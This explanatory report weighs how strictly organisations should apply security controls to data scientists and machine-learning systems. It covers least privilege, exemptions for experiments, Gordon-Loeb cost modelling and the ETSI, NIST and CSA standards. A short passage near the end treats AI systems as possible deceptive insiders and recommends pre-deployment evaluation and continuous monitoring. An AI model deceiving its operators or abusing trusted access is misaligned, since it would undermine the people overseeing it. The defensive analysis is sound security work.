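# Information-security controls for data scientists and machine learning systems

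## Security controls, data science work and the question of equal or stricter treatment

Information security is the protection of information, and the computers that hold it, against people and programs that have no right to read it, change it or cut off access to it. Organisations protect information with security controls, which are technical, organisational or physical measures that reduce a security risk, such as a password, a rule that two people sign off a payment, or a lock on the server room. Most office staff work under the same few controls and rarely think about them. These controls suit data scientists, who analyse data and build predictive models from it, less well because they want wide access to real records, run code that nobody in the organisation has checked, and build some models that are worth stealing. Their systems increasingly hold access rights as well. For example,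 a program that retrains a model every night has to log in to a database much as an employee does.

An organisation can treat data scientists and machine learning systems more loosely than everyone else, equally, or more strictly. Looser treatment exempts them from rules that get in the way of the work. Equal treatment applies the same minimum controls to everyone, with no exemptions. Stricter treatment adds restrictions to that minimum, for instance by letting analysts see sensitive records only inside a closed environment with no internet connection. The economic case for each option depends on how much harm the controls prevent and how much work they delay. Organisations need to decide separately for people and AI systems, because the answers can differ. A bank could reasonably put its data scientists under the same rules as its accountants while confining an AI agent (an AI system that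 carries out tasks by calling tools and acting on other systems) to reading a single table.

### The basic vocabulary

Security specialists usually describe what they protect in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. OpenSSF's *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from an open-source security foundation, gives the standard definitions. Confidentiality means limiting information to people allowed to see it. A thief who copies a customer list breaches confidentiality. Integrity means protecting information from improper change or destruction, such as a clerk secretly changing an account balance. Availability means timely and reliable access, which a company loses when ransomware locks its billing system.

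The division of information security into confidentiality, integrity and availability is at least fifty years old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a survey by the MIT computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, is the source of much of the field's vocabulary. Its opening part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, uses the same three categories but calls them unauthorised release, modification and denial of use. Two of its points apply directly to data science. A saboteur can alter information without seeing it, and the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system.

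*Access Controls*, a page in the AI security guide from the research organisation RAND, divides access control into several steps. Authentication verifies that people are who they claim to be, for example with a password and a code sent to a phone. Authorisation then determines what they may do, so a payroll clerk can open the payroll folder but not the legal one.

Assigning permissions person by person is slow and invites mistakes. Role-based access control, which David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised in 1992, attaches permissions to job roles and assigns people to those roles, so a new billing clerk receives the billing clerk's permissions on the first day. It became an American standard in 2004, and by 2010 it covered most users in enterprises of 500 or more, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's page *Role Based Access Control*. The method assumes that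 an administrator can work out beforehand which operations a given job requires.

Separation of duties divides a sensitive task among people so that no one person can abuse it alone. For example, the employee who enters a supplier's bank details cannot also release the payment. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, extends this principle to the security team, where the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit of it.

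Least privilege is the principle that comes up most often in arguments about data scientists. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) held that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Rijo (2026), in *Least-privilege access*, gives an example from advertising. If every employee of an agency has administrator rights over all 50 client accounts, one stolen login endangers all 50. If the stolen login belongs to a junior planner with standard access to three clients, only those three accounts are at risk. Just-in-time access, a newer refinement, grants rights on request for a limited time and then withdraws them automatically. The principle already covers AI agents because the 1975 wording includes programs, but how well such limits work on agents is a question for experiments.

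An organisation starts from a control baseline, the minimum set of these measures for all systems of a given sensitivity. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* has three security baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so a system that displays a canteen menu needs far fewer controls than a medical records database. An overlay adjusts a baseline for one kind of system. NIST is still drafting several overlays for AI in its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which was called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* until October 2026. Where a baseline control will not work, an organisation can substitute a compensating control, which must give equivalent or comparable protection under NIST's *compensating controls* definition. For example, a hospital might put a scanner that is too old to run antivirus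 software on a separate network.

### One project, from raw data to live service

Suppose a telephone company wants to predict which customers will cancel their contracts (churn). The project would go through the usual stages. *Landseer* (2026), a study of defences for machine learning, lists these as data processing, training, testing and deployment.

The project starts in the company's data warehouse, a central database of customers' names, addresses, call records and payment histories, including who cancelled and when. The engineers who run the warehouse have access to it, and the data scientist receives permission to read it. A thief would steal the customer records, but a saboteur would do better to change the column recording who cancelled, or add false customers, because the model is trained on this data. *SecMLOps* (2026), a framework for securing machine learning projects, identifies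 this threat, called data poisoning, at the data stage.

The data scientist copies an extract into a notebook, an interactive document that shows code beside its results. In many companies, this second copy is less well protected than the one in the warehouse. The saved file may still contain printed rows of customer data or a database password that someone typed into it. The data scientist, the administrators of the notebook server and any colleague who receives a copy have access. So does every software package that the notebook loads, because a package normally runs with the rights of the person who runs it.

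Once an approach looks promising, the code moves to a scheduled training run on larger machines. The run has its own login, a non-human identity, which can read the training data and save finished models. Besides the data, an attacker could copy half-trained versions of the model and the log of what the company has tried and what worked. Anyone who can edit the training script can make the model ignore a chosen group of customers, and its overall accuracy might barely change. Testing on data held back from training is more likely to catch a poor model than a narrow change like this.

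The finished model goes into a model store, a library of versions ready for use. The valuable part of a model is its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A rival would gain little from the weights of a model that predicts customer churn, but for a company that trains large language models, the weights may be the most valuable thing it owns. Write access to the store is at least as sensitive as read access, because anyone who replaces the model file controls what the live service does.

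At the last stage, the service scores customers each night and sends the retention team a list of people to call. The service account reads live customer records, the retention staff see the scores, and other applications may query the model. Even someone who can only query the model may learn about the people in its training data, an attack known as model inversion. *SecMLOps* includes controls against this attack at deployment, as well as a barrier between users and the weights.

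Some assets span several stages. The inventory in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) includes third-party libraries, the configuration files that assemble the software, experiment records, monitoring dashboards and audit logs. An attacker who can rewrite the logs can hide a theft at any of the earlier stages.

Job titles matter here only where they change what access people need. A data scientist explores data and builds models, and so needs to read widely. A machine learning engineer turns a model into a dependable service and needs to change pipelines, the model store and the live system, often without reading customer records. An AI researcher, as the term is used here, develops new kinds of model or new ways of training them, and the sensitive assets are weights, training code and unpublished results. The practitioner twolodzko notes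 in *Data Scientists Write Bad Code or Maybe That's Not the Problem?* that companies commonly hand a data scientist's code to engineers to "productionize", and that handover is a natural point at which to separate duties. In a small firm one person does both jobs and can alter the data, the model and the service without a colleague noticing.

### Where the work departs from office and software work

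Data science differs most sharply from ordinary software work in needing real data during development, which ordinary software practice forbids. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says that developers "should never have access to production data". For most software the rule causes little trouble, since a programmer can test an invoice form on invented customers. But a churn model trained on invented customers learns only what their inventor assumed about why people leave. *Don’t make it difficult for a data scientists to access data*, a playbook by the consultancy Equal Experts, makes this the centre of its case for looser treatment, arguing that managers who insist on mocked, obfuscated or small samples do not understand how the "shape and nuance" of real data affect a model. The consultancy has an interest in projects that move quickly, but the much more cautious IRS, the US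 tax agency, also accepts that dummy data is not feasible for income modelling that has to match the entire population of state and federal returns. The IRS also warns that test environments often have weaker security than production systems.

An organisation can reduce the risk of using real data in a weakly protected environment by changing the data or strengthening the environment. NIST's catalogue takes the second approach. It requires organisations to approve, document and control any use of live data in development, and to protect the development environment at the same level as the data in it. The rule treats everyone equally, but a data scientist's notebook server ends up under much heavier controls than a web developer's test machine because it holds real data. The software company GitLab has a similar rule. Its *Data Team Data Management Page* places every device that can reach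 the data warehouse in Tier 1, the same tier as the warehouse, whoever is using it. Much of the disagreement between "equal" and "stricter" treatment is about whether the baseline should depend on the person or the data.

The draft guidance for AI is less clear on this. In an outline for its overlay on predictive models, NIST (2026) assumes that data theft may do less harm during development and training, where ordinary IT measures may prevent it, than after deployment. That looks doubtful for the telephone company, because the notebook and the training run contain the full customer records, while the live service returns only scores.

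Data scientists also cannot say in advance what data they will need. *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks* (2025), a study of working scientists, defines exploratory programming as prototyping and iterating without specifications or goals fixed beforehand. For example, a data scientist has to join the complaints table to the customer table to find out whether complaint calls predict churn. Least privilege and role-based access both depend on knowing what a job requires, which in exploratory work becomes clear only at the end. A company can grant access to the whole warehouse at the start, which is simple but exposes a lot of data, or make the data scientist request each table, which is slow. Just-in-time access helps if approval takes minutes, but does little if it takes two weeks. The company can also grant broad read access and monitor it closely as a compensating control, although a log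 that nobody reads hardly gives comparable protection. Posit, which sells data science software, advises data scientists to explain to security staff the business value of their access, including permission to write to a database. That may well improve relations, but it does not reduce what an attacker could reach with a stolen login.

Data scientists also differ from other staff in their use of outside software, though the difference is one of degree. Most office workers install nothing. Software developers install many packages, usually from a shared list that colleagues can review. Data scientists constantly try new ones because useful methods keep appearing as open-source code, and Equal Experts complains of environments where each library must pass a slow approval process. The way people use notebooks makes this riskier. Users run fragments of code one at a time and in any order, and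 the study of scientists found that this, together with the lack of package management, made work hard to reproduce. A security team then has trouble working out what ran. According to *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025), data scientists are skilled in their own disciplines but are often not very familiar with software development practice, so they may have had the least training in checking new code despite having the greatest freedom to run it.

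Model files are a less obvious hazard because they look like data but can behave like programs. Python's pickle format, long a common choice, rebuilds a saved model in memory by following instructions inside the file, and whoever made the file can add an instruction to copy passwords or contact an outside machine. The model may still load normally, so the victim may notice nothing. Formats that store only numbers remove this particular danger. Another approach is to watch what the file does. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) presents a tool that traces the requests a running model makes to the operating system and picks out the ones that matter for security, and reports trying it on 77,974 real models. An office rule against opening unknown programs does not help much if staff do not think of a model as a program.

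Finally, the pipelines hold credentials of their own. NIST's 2026 outline suggests a separate, unshared identity for each training pipeline, inference service and monitoring agent, with every service account restricted to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. Companies that skip this step tend to run everything under one powerful account, because it is convenient and nothing breaks. Saltzer and Schroeder explained in 1975 that to find out whether a user they called O'Hara could reach a file, one must check O'Hara's own permissions and also whether O'Hara can change the permissions. A machine learning pipeline adds another route, because if O'Hara can edit a script that runs under the pipeline's account, O'Hara can read whatever the pipeline reads, even with strict limits on O'Hara's personal login.

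## Arguments from risk and cost

An organisation can take one of four positions on security controls for data scientists: exempt experimental work, treat all staff equally, apply stricter controls by role, or apply stricter controls by asset. Controls by role apply to everyone with a given job, such as all data scientists. Controls by asset apply to anyone who handles a sensitive asset, such as a table of customer records or a model's weights, whatever their job title.

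### Exemption for experimental work

Security rules mostly suit stable systems that many people depend on. Experiments, by contrast, use unusual hardware and software that researchers change as results come in, and no customer notices if a test machine fails. A rule that only approved software may run doesn't hinder an accountant, but it can stop an experiment altogether.

Several universities have turned this argument into a procedure. Florida State University's standard *4-OP-H-25.20 Request for Exception to IT Security Policy* allows exceptions where strict compliance "would significantly impair" research or other missions, provided that compensating controls are in place. At the University of Nebraska (2022), applicants request an exception for three, six or twelve months, list the users, systems and data involved, and explain why no alternative is feasible. The time limit is useful because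 successful experiments tend to become services and keep their loose settings.

Customers whose records leak from a test machine are harmed as much as if the records had leaked from the live one, even if the analyst considers the work experimental. University of Missouri System's *Use of test servers, systems and cloud-app environments in the University environment* tells staff to keep protected data off test systems. If business needs require such data there, staff must restrict the machine to the university's own network addresses, admit as few users as possible and protect it to at least level 3 of the university's data classification. The case for exempting experimental work is therefore good when the data is public or invented, but weak for something like the telephone company's churn model.

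An intruder may also want the machine more than the data on it. Stanford's research computing policy, *Information Security*, treats attacks launched from hijacked research systems as a significant risk. It also supports compensating controls, allowing research systems to run with reduced defences if they have "commensurately enhanced misuse detection and mitigation measures". For example, a laboratory that has to leave a machine open to outside collaborators would watch it more closely for intruders and be ready to disconnect it.

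Stanford makes the lead researcher responsible for security and requires a full-time IT professional to oversee the systems. Projects with only low-risk data must install software fixes quickly and follow their IT staff's policies, and any machine with a public internet address must send its security logs to a central system. Projects with riskier data can either follow the university's general security rules or assess their own risks and write their own security policy with local IT staff.

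This trade works well for a hijacked machine, because the damage grows by the hour and quick detection prevents most of it. It works much less well for stolen records, because detecting the theft afterwards does not recover them. The policy also doesn't define how to measure "commensurately", so somebody has to judge how much monitoring makes up for a missing defence. Stanford limits the problem by basing the required level of care solely on the riskiest data in the project. In that respect the policy agrees with the asset position.

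### Equal controls and the problem of exploration

The best argument for equal controls is that an attacker needs only one weak login, from any user, and a single baseline with no exemptions leaves no weaker group to target. A single baseline is also simpler to audit, and the security team does not have to argue every case. Guidance from the UK Cabinet Office takes this approach. Teams define roles, give each role the least privilege its ordinary work needs, and provide time-limited rights on demand for privileged tasks.

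One worry is that organisations will meet a minimum standard and then stop improving. Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System*, modelled a planned Japanese scheme that rates companies' security from three to five stars. In their simulations, generous subsidies for reaching three stars could weaken companies' incentive to go on to four, which they call the "checkbox compliance trap". The results are simulated and concern whole companies, but a team inside a company could easily do the same, passing its audit and doing no more even though it holds the company's most sensitive data.

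The more serious objection is that the same rule restricts some kinds of work more than others. Least privilege suits a payroll clerk, whose manager can list the necessary files in advance, but not an exploratory project like the churn model, where the analyst discovers which data matter only during the work. According to *Incompatibilities Between Current Practices in Statistical Data Analysis and Differential Privacy* (2023), most statistical researchers "do not know ahead of time exactly what analyses will be run".

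Hiding the records from the analyst does not remove the difficulty. Under differential privacy, a system adds random noise to its answers and counts each answer against a fixed budget of privacy loss. Exploration uses up that budget quickly. Two analysts who run the same analysis can use twice as much of it as one would, and the data's owners must divide it among people whose questions they cannot foresee.

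In practice managers guess how much access people need, and they tend to grant too much. Tuck School of Business' *A Longer Leash* cites a 2008 study of an investment bank in which 50 to 90 per cent of employees had more access to data than their work required. The business professor M. Eric Johnson concludes there that least access is "broken everywhere". Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025), in *The Data Enclave Advantage*, attribute this to organisations writing broad database roles to avoid slowing people down. Permissions then accumulate because they are easier to grant than to revoke.

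The usual reply is to grant access in stages, as exploration reveals what access is needed. In *Cloud Kotta* (2016), a cloud system for research analytics, users start with no privileges and gain them when required. They receive only a short-lived credential when they log in, can analyse but not download some datasets, and have all their use of data logged. Official statistics work in a similar way. Researchers start with public data and go to a restricted facility for analyses that the public data cannot support, so nobody has to list every use beforehand. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) concedes that this can slow research but calls it unavoidable for now.

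Bistolfi and two colleagues propose a just-in-time version for company databases. An isolated environment, the enclave, pulls in only an agreed slice of data, such as one region's last three months, and disconnects from the source before the analyst can query the data. A "data contract" fixes who may use the slice, for how long and for what purpose, so a stolen login exposes only that slice. All three work for or advise a company that promotes the design, and they report no trial of it. Analysts doing exploratory work would also have trouble naming the purpose and slice that the contract requires.

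The scheme in *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives* (Zhao and Johnson, 2010) suits exploration better because the firm judges access after the data has been used. Employees start with basic access and can escalate into controlled data without waiting for approval. The firm later audits what they did and penalises abuse. An auditor can see what the churn analyst used the complaints table for, which no approver could have known in advance. In the paper's game-theoretic model, audits and incentives together can control both excessive and insufficient access. Zhao and Johnson do not recommend the scheme for a firm's most sensitive information. The penalty also deters only employees, not outsiders who have an employee's password or AI agents, which earn no salary.

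### Stricter controls by role or by asset

The argument for controls based on role is that data scientists create exposures that nobody has listed. Towards Data Science's *Is your Data Science team increasing your cyber exposure?*, an opinion piece by a consultant, criticizes the practice of leaving extracts unencrypted outside the IT department's control and sometimes emailing them, but doesn't measure how often this happens. If it is common, a rule for every data scientist, such as requiring encrypted laptops and one approved place for working files, would cover copies that a rule about the central database misses.

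The argument is stronger in AI laboratories, where some of the most valuable assets are ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the techniques behind better models exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. An employee can give one away in a conference talk. Since nobody can lock up an idea, the controls have to apply to people, mainly by limiting how many of them know all of it.

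One objection is that a job title is a poor guide to what someone can access. Controls based on title would burden a data scientist who forecasts sales from public weather records but not a database administrator who can copy every table. Controls on people can also drive good people away. An article in Just Security considers the hardest case, foreign researchers in American AI laboratories, and rejects both ignoring the risk and barring the researchers. It recommends technology control plans, which companies in other industries have used for decades to manage foreign employees' access to export-controlled technology. These plans start from the controlled technology, so they are closer to basing controls on the asset than on the profession.

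Controls based on assets put the burden where harm would arise. They cover any administrator, contractor, nightly program or data scientist with access to a sensitive asset, but not a data scientist who only forecasts umbrella sales. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes applying this idea to AI systems, at "great cost and delays" to research. The company reserved its strictest safeguards for cyber-related work and for any work involving Astra, then an upcoming model that it thought might have critical hacking ability.

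Assigning controls by asset requires an inventory, and data science produces assets faster than anyone can list them. Two harmless tables can become a sensitive one when an analyst joins them, for instance if one holds customer numbers with home addresses and the other holds customer numbers with calls to a debt helpline. Stanford's rule gives a project the classification of its riskiest data, which covers ordinary copies but may miss a combination that nobody has classified. For data and model files, assigning controls by asset still seems the better default, with a few role-wide rules about laptops and storage for the copies that those controls miss. Research secrets are even harder to list, but for them controls by role and by asset are largely the same, because the asset is knowledge that a person holds.

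*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) applies personnel security to AI systems because, like staff, they vary in trustworthiness and can do harm from a trusted position. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, expects them to pose the same insider risks as people in government. It recommends adapting established measures, such as evaluation before deployment and continuous monitoring. These measures are a sensible minimum, but personnel security also relies partly on people's fear of dismissal or prosecution, which does not apply to AI systems.

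Restricting a program is also often easier than restricting a person. An agent that scores customers every night reads the same table each time, so least privilege is easy to apply and inconveniences nobody. An agent that explores data freely is as hard to restrict as a human analyst, and there is less reason to trust it. A job notice from OpenAI describes a single access system for staff and agents, in which staff get sensitive access for a limited time and agents get expiring permissions for particular actions.

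### The Gordon-Loeb model

Security economists have a standard way to ask how much protection is worth buying. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider one company protecting one set of information against one threat. Three quantities describe the situation: the money lost if a breach happens (λ), the probability that someone attacks (t), and the vulnerability (v), which is the probability that an attack succeeds. They write L for t × λ, so the expected loss with no new spending is vL. Spending an amount z lowers the vulnerability to S(z, v), and the company's net benefit is

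[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

The model's result depends heavily on its assumptions. In the model, each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the dollar before it, and no finite sum removes the risk entirely. The company can spend any amount and pays no fixed cost to start. It is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million like a certain loss of $10,000. The loss must not be catastrophic, so the model cannot be applied directly to the theft of weights with national security value. Spending lowers the vulnerability but does not change the threat, although Gordon and Loeb add that where each employee with access counts as a threat, restricting access reduces the threat too. This is a small argument for the asset position within the model.

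Their best-known result, which they prove for two families of curves for S, is that optimal spending never exceeds 1/e, about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. The reason is easiest to see in the family S = v^(αz+1), where α measures how productive the spending is. Each dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so the remaining expected loss is vL × e^(−kz), with k = −α ln v. Setting the marginal benefit to one gives z = ln(kvL)/k. Dividing by vL and writing y for kvL gives the share of the expected loss worth spending, ln(y)/y, which peaks at 1/e when y = e. If spending works badly (y below 1), the company should spend nothing, and if it works very well, a small sum is enough.

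In the same family, with an illustrative potential loss of $400,000 and α of 0.00001, spending is worthwhile only when the vulnerability lies between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range the information is safe enough, and above it a modest sum reduces the risk too little. A notebook server on which fifty people have installed their own software may be above the range, and the company might do better to move the sensitive data elsewhere than to harden the server a little. But in the other family, S = v/(αz+1)^β, the best spending keeps rising with vulnerability. The advice therefore depends on the shape of the curve, and Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, sees no reason to assume that either family describes a real case.

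Gordon and Loeb had left open whether the ceiling held for every curve that met their conditions. Willemson showed that it does not, by building curves that meet them and justify spending up to half the expected loss. Relaxing a smoothness condition raises the limit to nearly 100 per cent. In the extreme case, each dollar reduces the risk almost as much as the one before until the risk is gone, so the company has no reason to stop early. The limit can rise further when attackers weigh their own costs. In the model of *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), a rational defender may spend up to the whole potential loss L. Gordon and Loeb, with Lei Zhou, still recommend 37 per cent as a general limit for AI-driven threats, according to Maryland Smith's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026).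 It is safer to treat the 37 per cent figure as a warning that spending close to the expected loss needs a special reason.

The model does favour the asset position in one practical respect, because it works one information set at a time and does not consider job titles. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) sets out the procedure: value each set, estimate its probability of a breach, put the combinations in a grid, and add money to each cell as long as the next $1 million saves more than $1 million. In its example of a hypothetical manufacturer, a $100 million set with a 60 per cent chance of a breach receives $4 million, more than an equally valuable set with an 80 per cent chance, because early spending on the more vulnerable set reduces the risk so much that less additional spending is worthwhile.

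### An invented example

In this invented example, a company employs 20 data scientists, and its security team wants them to work only inside a locked-down remote desktop. The control would take 2 hours a week from each of them for 46 weeks a year. At $100 an hour, that costs 20 × 2 × 46 × $100 = $184,000 a year. The control would also cut the yearly probability of a $5 million breach from 4 to 1 per cent, a benefit of 3 per cent of $5 million, or $150,000 a year, so it loses money. If only 4 of the 20 handle the sensitive data and account for all the risk, applying the control only to them would cost $36,800 a year for the same benefit.

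| Who uses the remote desktop | Yearly cost | Yearly benefit | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | $184,000 | $150,000 | −$34,000 |
| Only the 4 who handle the sensitive data | $36,800 | $150,000 | +$113,200 |
| All 20, if the starting probability is 5 per cent | $184,000 | $200,000 | +$16,000 |
| All 20, if customers would lose a further $5 million | $184,000 | $300,000 | +$116,000 |

The assumption that all the risk runs through 4 people favors the narrow control. Some of the other 16 may have an old copy of the data, or may be able to edit a script that runs under a more powerful account. But the narrow control needs to deliver only a quarter of the promised benefit to break even. Extending it to the other 16 costs another $147,200, which pays only if nearly all the risk reduction comes from them. So the case for the narrow version holds even if the assumptions about who can access what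 are quite wrong, as long as the 4 carry a fair part of the risk.

The example also shows how a company could misuse the 37 per cent limit. The expected loss is 4 per cent of $5 million, or $200,000, so the limit is about $74,000. A control that cost $100,000 and had the same effect would exceed the limit but still leave the company $50,000 better off. The limit assumes that the company can buy security in any quantity, but a remote desktop is either in use or not. Kanai and Matsuura therefore rebuilt the model around discrete steps.

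The third row of the table is more troubling, because raising the annual probability of a breach from 4 to 5 per cent reverses the decision, and no company can tell the two apart. At 4 per cent, a breach happens about once in 25 years, so a company's own history is almost no help in estimating the probability. Gordon and Loeb admit that no simple procedure yields these probabilities. The price of the analysts' time is also a guess. The $100 covers an hour of work but not the loss from delivering a model a month late, which could be far larger.

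The last row includes people whom the company's own calculation leaves out. If a breach exposed customers to fraud, their losses would not appear in the $5 million unless they sued successfully or left. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the Gordon-Loeb model that adds these outside costs to the private costs. On the invented figures, that makes the control worth having for all 20 people. The company would still be $34,000 a year worse off if it adopted the control, so it has no financial reason to do so unless a law or contract makes it liable for its customers' losses.

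## What security standards and regulations require

The company in the last example had no financial reason to protect its customers, because it did not bear their losses. Laws and contracts can create such a reason, and many do so by referring to a security standard, which is a published set of requirements agreed on by a committee of specialists. Most companies follow standards voluntarily, but a standard becomes binding when a government or a large customer writes it into a contract. For example, US federal contractors must implement NIST's catalogue SP 800-53. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary, NIST's 2026 draft on AI data centres could become binding in the same way, although NIST presents it as voluntary for private companies.

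Almost all AI security standards keep everyone under the general baseline and add controls for AI work. Most of the added controls apply to AI systems and the environments where people build them, and only a few apply to data scientists as a profession.

### The general baseline and what AI adds

In 2021 ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, which lists ordinary IT security measures alongside measures specific to machine learning. In 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its American counterpart CISA issued *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which cover AI systems from design through to operation. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) covers much of the same ground but has a more formal status than these two advisory documents. ETSI, a European standards body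 for telecommunications and information technology, adopted it as a European Standard (EN 304 223) in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting standards. Compliance is voluntary for companies, but customers and regulators across Europe now have one text to refer to.

ETSI sets out 13 principles with numbered provisions, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Many provisions extend what an organisation already does. For example, it has to add AI to its security training and check outside components for AI-specific risks as part of its existing software process.

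ETSI therefore assumes that an organisation already manages its security. The usual standard for this is ISO/IEC 27001, which requires an organisation to assess its information risks, choose controls and keep checking them. An annex lists controls to choose from. OWASP's *General controls*, part of a guide by a non-profit community of software security specialists, treats the whole ISO 27000 to 27005 range as applicable to AI systems because they are IT systems. The organisation also has to cover AI-specific assets, such as training data and model parameters, and consider attacks during development and through the model's inputs as well as conventional attacks on running systems.

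ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI governance in roughly the way ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security. According to OWASP, ISO/IEC 42001 does not go into how to train models, or how and when engineers use sensitive data. A telephone company certified to both standards would therefore still rely on its own risk assessment to decide how to handle the customer extract in a notebook.

The Cloud Security Alliance has gone furthest in listing the security controls that AI systems need beyond the ordinary ones. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes a catalogue of 247 controls in 18 domains. It includes all 207 controls from the Alliance's general cloud catalogue, *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4.1* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), so about 84 per cent of the AI catalogue is ordinary cloud security. Of the other 40 controls, 13 form a new domain on model security, which covers threats such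 as poisoned models and stolen weights. One of these 13 deals with saving models in a safe format, because formats such as Python's pickle are unsafe.

### How NIST's overlays work

NIST is building its additions as overlays on SP 800-53. In its *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance for a specific technology, or set values that a control leaves open, such as how often to scan for weaknesses. The premise is that AI systems need security methods similar to those for other software.

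The annotated outline that NIST issued in January 2026 applies this to predictive AI, the family that includes the churn model. NIST starts from its own list of known attacks on machine learning and matches each attack to controls in the catalogue. It then marks the controls that an organisation should already have if it has implemented the moderate baseline. Finally, it tailors the controls to two uses, predicting which machines need maintenance and screening job applicants.

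NIST works through 11 controls as examples. Five are already in the moderate baseline: least privilege, baseline configuration, impact analysis, vulnerability scanning and automated monitoring. For these, NIST mostly adds explanation. Under the general scanning control, for instance, an organisation chooses how often to scan for weaknesses. For a predictive model, NIST suggests scanning at deployment and after any significant change to the model or pipeline, and notes that machine learning libraries change often.

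The other six controls come from outside the moderate baseline. Three cover how developers model threats, set quality metrics and reuse information about past threats. The remaining three require the organisation to detect denial-of-service attacks, prevent data theft and detect unauthorised commands in the running system. NIST marks no change to the wording of any of the 11 requirements, so the extra strictness comes entirely from these six controls. It also lists 48 further candidates, including one that would minimise personal information in testing, training and research, which comes close to the churn analyst's daily work.

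NIST's outline applies the added control against data theft only to deployment and maintenance, on the doubtful assumption that theft may do less harm during development. This leaves a gap for data scientists, because a telephone company that followed the outline exactly would protect their notebooks with only the baseline controls.

The overlays assume that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, which most private companies have no duty to do. An organisation that hasn't would be adding six controls without necessarily having the ones they build on. NIST has asked for comments on this assumption and for alternatives to it. Use of the overlays is also voluntary, and NIST describes them as a starting point from which organisations can take as many or as few suggestions as they like.

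NIST is well behind its timetable. It first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, then moved the date in its January outline to the third quarter of that year, which ended in June 2026. In early December 2026 the project page still had no draft overlay, and its latest document was the January outline. The most recent change was on 20 October 2026, when NIST gave the project its present name, COSIS for short, because an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST did not alter its earlier documents, so the new name does not affect the controls.

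Overlays for AI agents come last in the planned order, and NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. NIST (2026) released a new draft of its list of attacks on 9 November, this time focused on agents, and is taking comments until 18 December. The agent overlays will probably build on this draft, since the overlays start from such a list.

### Rules for the people who build models

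The rules for people treat data scientists much like other staff. ETSI does not give data scientists narrower access rights than others, but it requires organisations to tailor AI security training to staff members' roles (provision 5.1.1-1.1) and to train developers in secure coding for AI. A data scientist would learn about poisoned data and malicious model files, while an accountant might learn not to paste client records into a chatbot.

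ETSI provision 5.2.2-3 requires developers to create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that enforce separation and least privilege. ETSI's reason is that training data from non-public sources is allowed only in the training and development environments. For the telephone company, this would mean a closed workspace for the churn project and no customer extract on anyone's laptop. The restriction covers everyone who enters the workspace, including an engineer who only repairs its servers, so it is much closer to control by asset than to control by role. Read literally, the provision would also bar the same customer records from the billing system, where they have to be. ETSI presumably means only the copy prepared for training.

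OWASP gives the same justification more directly, asking for more protection of AI development environments because they typically hold sensitive data. For example, a security team might install malware detection on engineers' machines because of the training data on them. OWASP also tells organisations not to isolate AI engineering, and sees no need for a separate secure development framework for AI. This is compatible with extra protection for machines and data because it concerns how people write, review and test code. OWASP wants data scientists to follow the same practices as other programmers and ideally to work in the same teams.

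Microsoft's AI risk assessment, which adapts the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, is stricter. Research systems and accounts should have no access to production databases, and anyone who wants data should go through a formal process that includes management approval. Some kinds of data may be unable to move into a development environment, in which case data scientists might have to work in "a secure intermediary environment". Microsoft also requires separate accounts, because when several people or processes share one, nobody can properly audit who read what, and a single stolen login exposes all the data leaving production.

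This would stop the churn analyst from reading the data warehouse only if a warehouse counts as a production database. Many companies would say it does not, because no live service depends on it, although it holds the same records. A rule based on what a database contains would avoid this ambiguity. Requiring management approval also brings back the familiar problem with exploratory work.

The most specific rules about data scientists are in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), which are for companies that develop, train and distribute models. The controls themselves are the same for everyone. The one on least privilege is a single sentence that mentions no profession. Data scientists appear only in the guidance under the controls. There the Alliance recommends:

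- regular checks of permissions, "especially for data scientists and model developers", who may need elevated privileges
- separate access for data scientists, for the engineers who run machine learning systems and for platform administrators
- independent oversight wherever the same person would otherwise train, validate and deploy a model
- time limits on access to training data, and approval by the data's owner
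- separation between access to training data and access to the finished weights

The first recommendation is to check data scientists more closely because they may need more access than other staff. This works like a compensating control, so it does not fit neatly into either the equal or the stricter position. The next three recommendations would be ordinary in a payments department.

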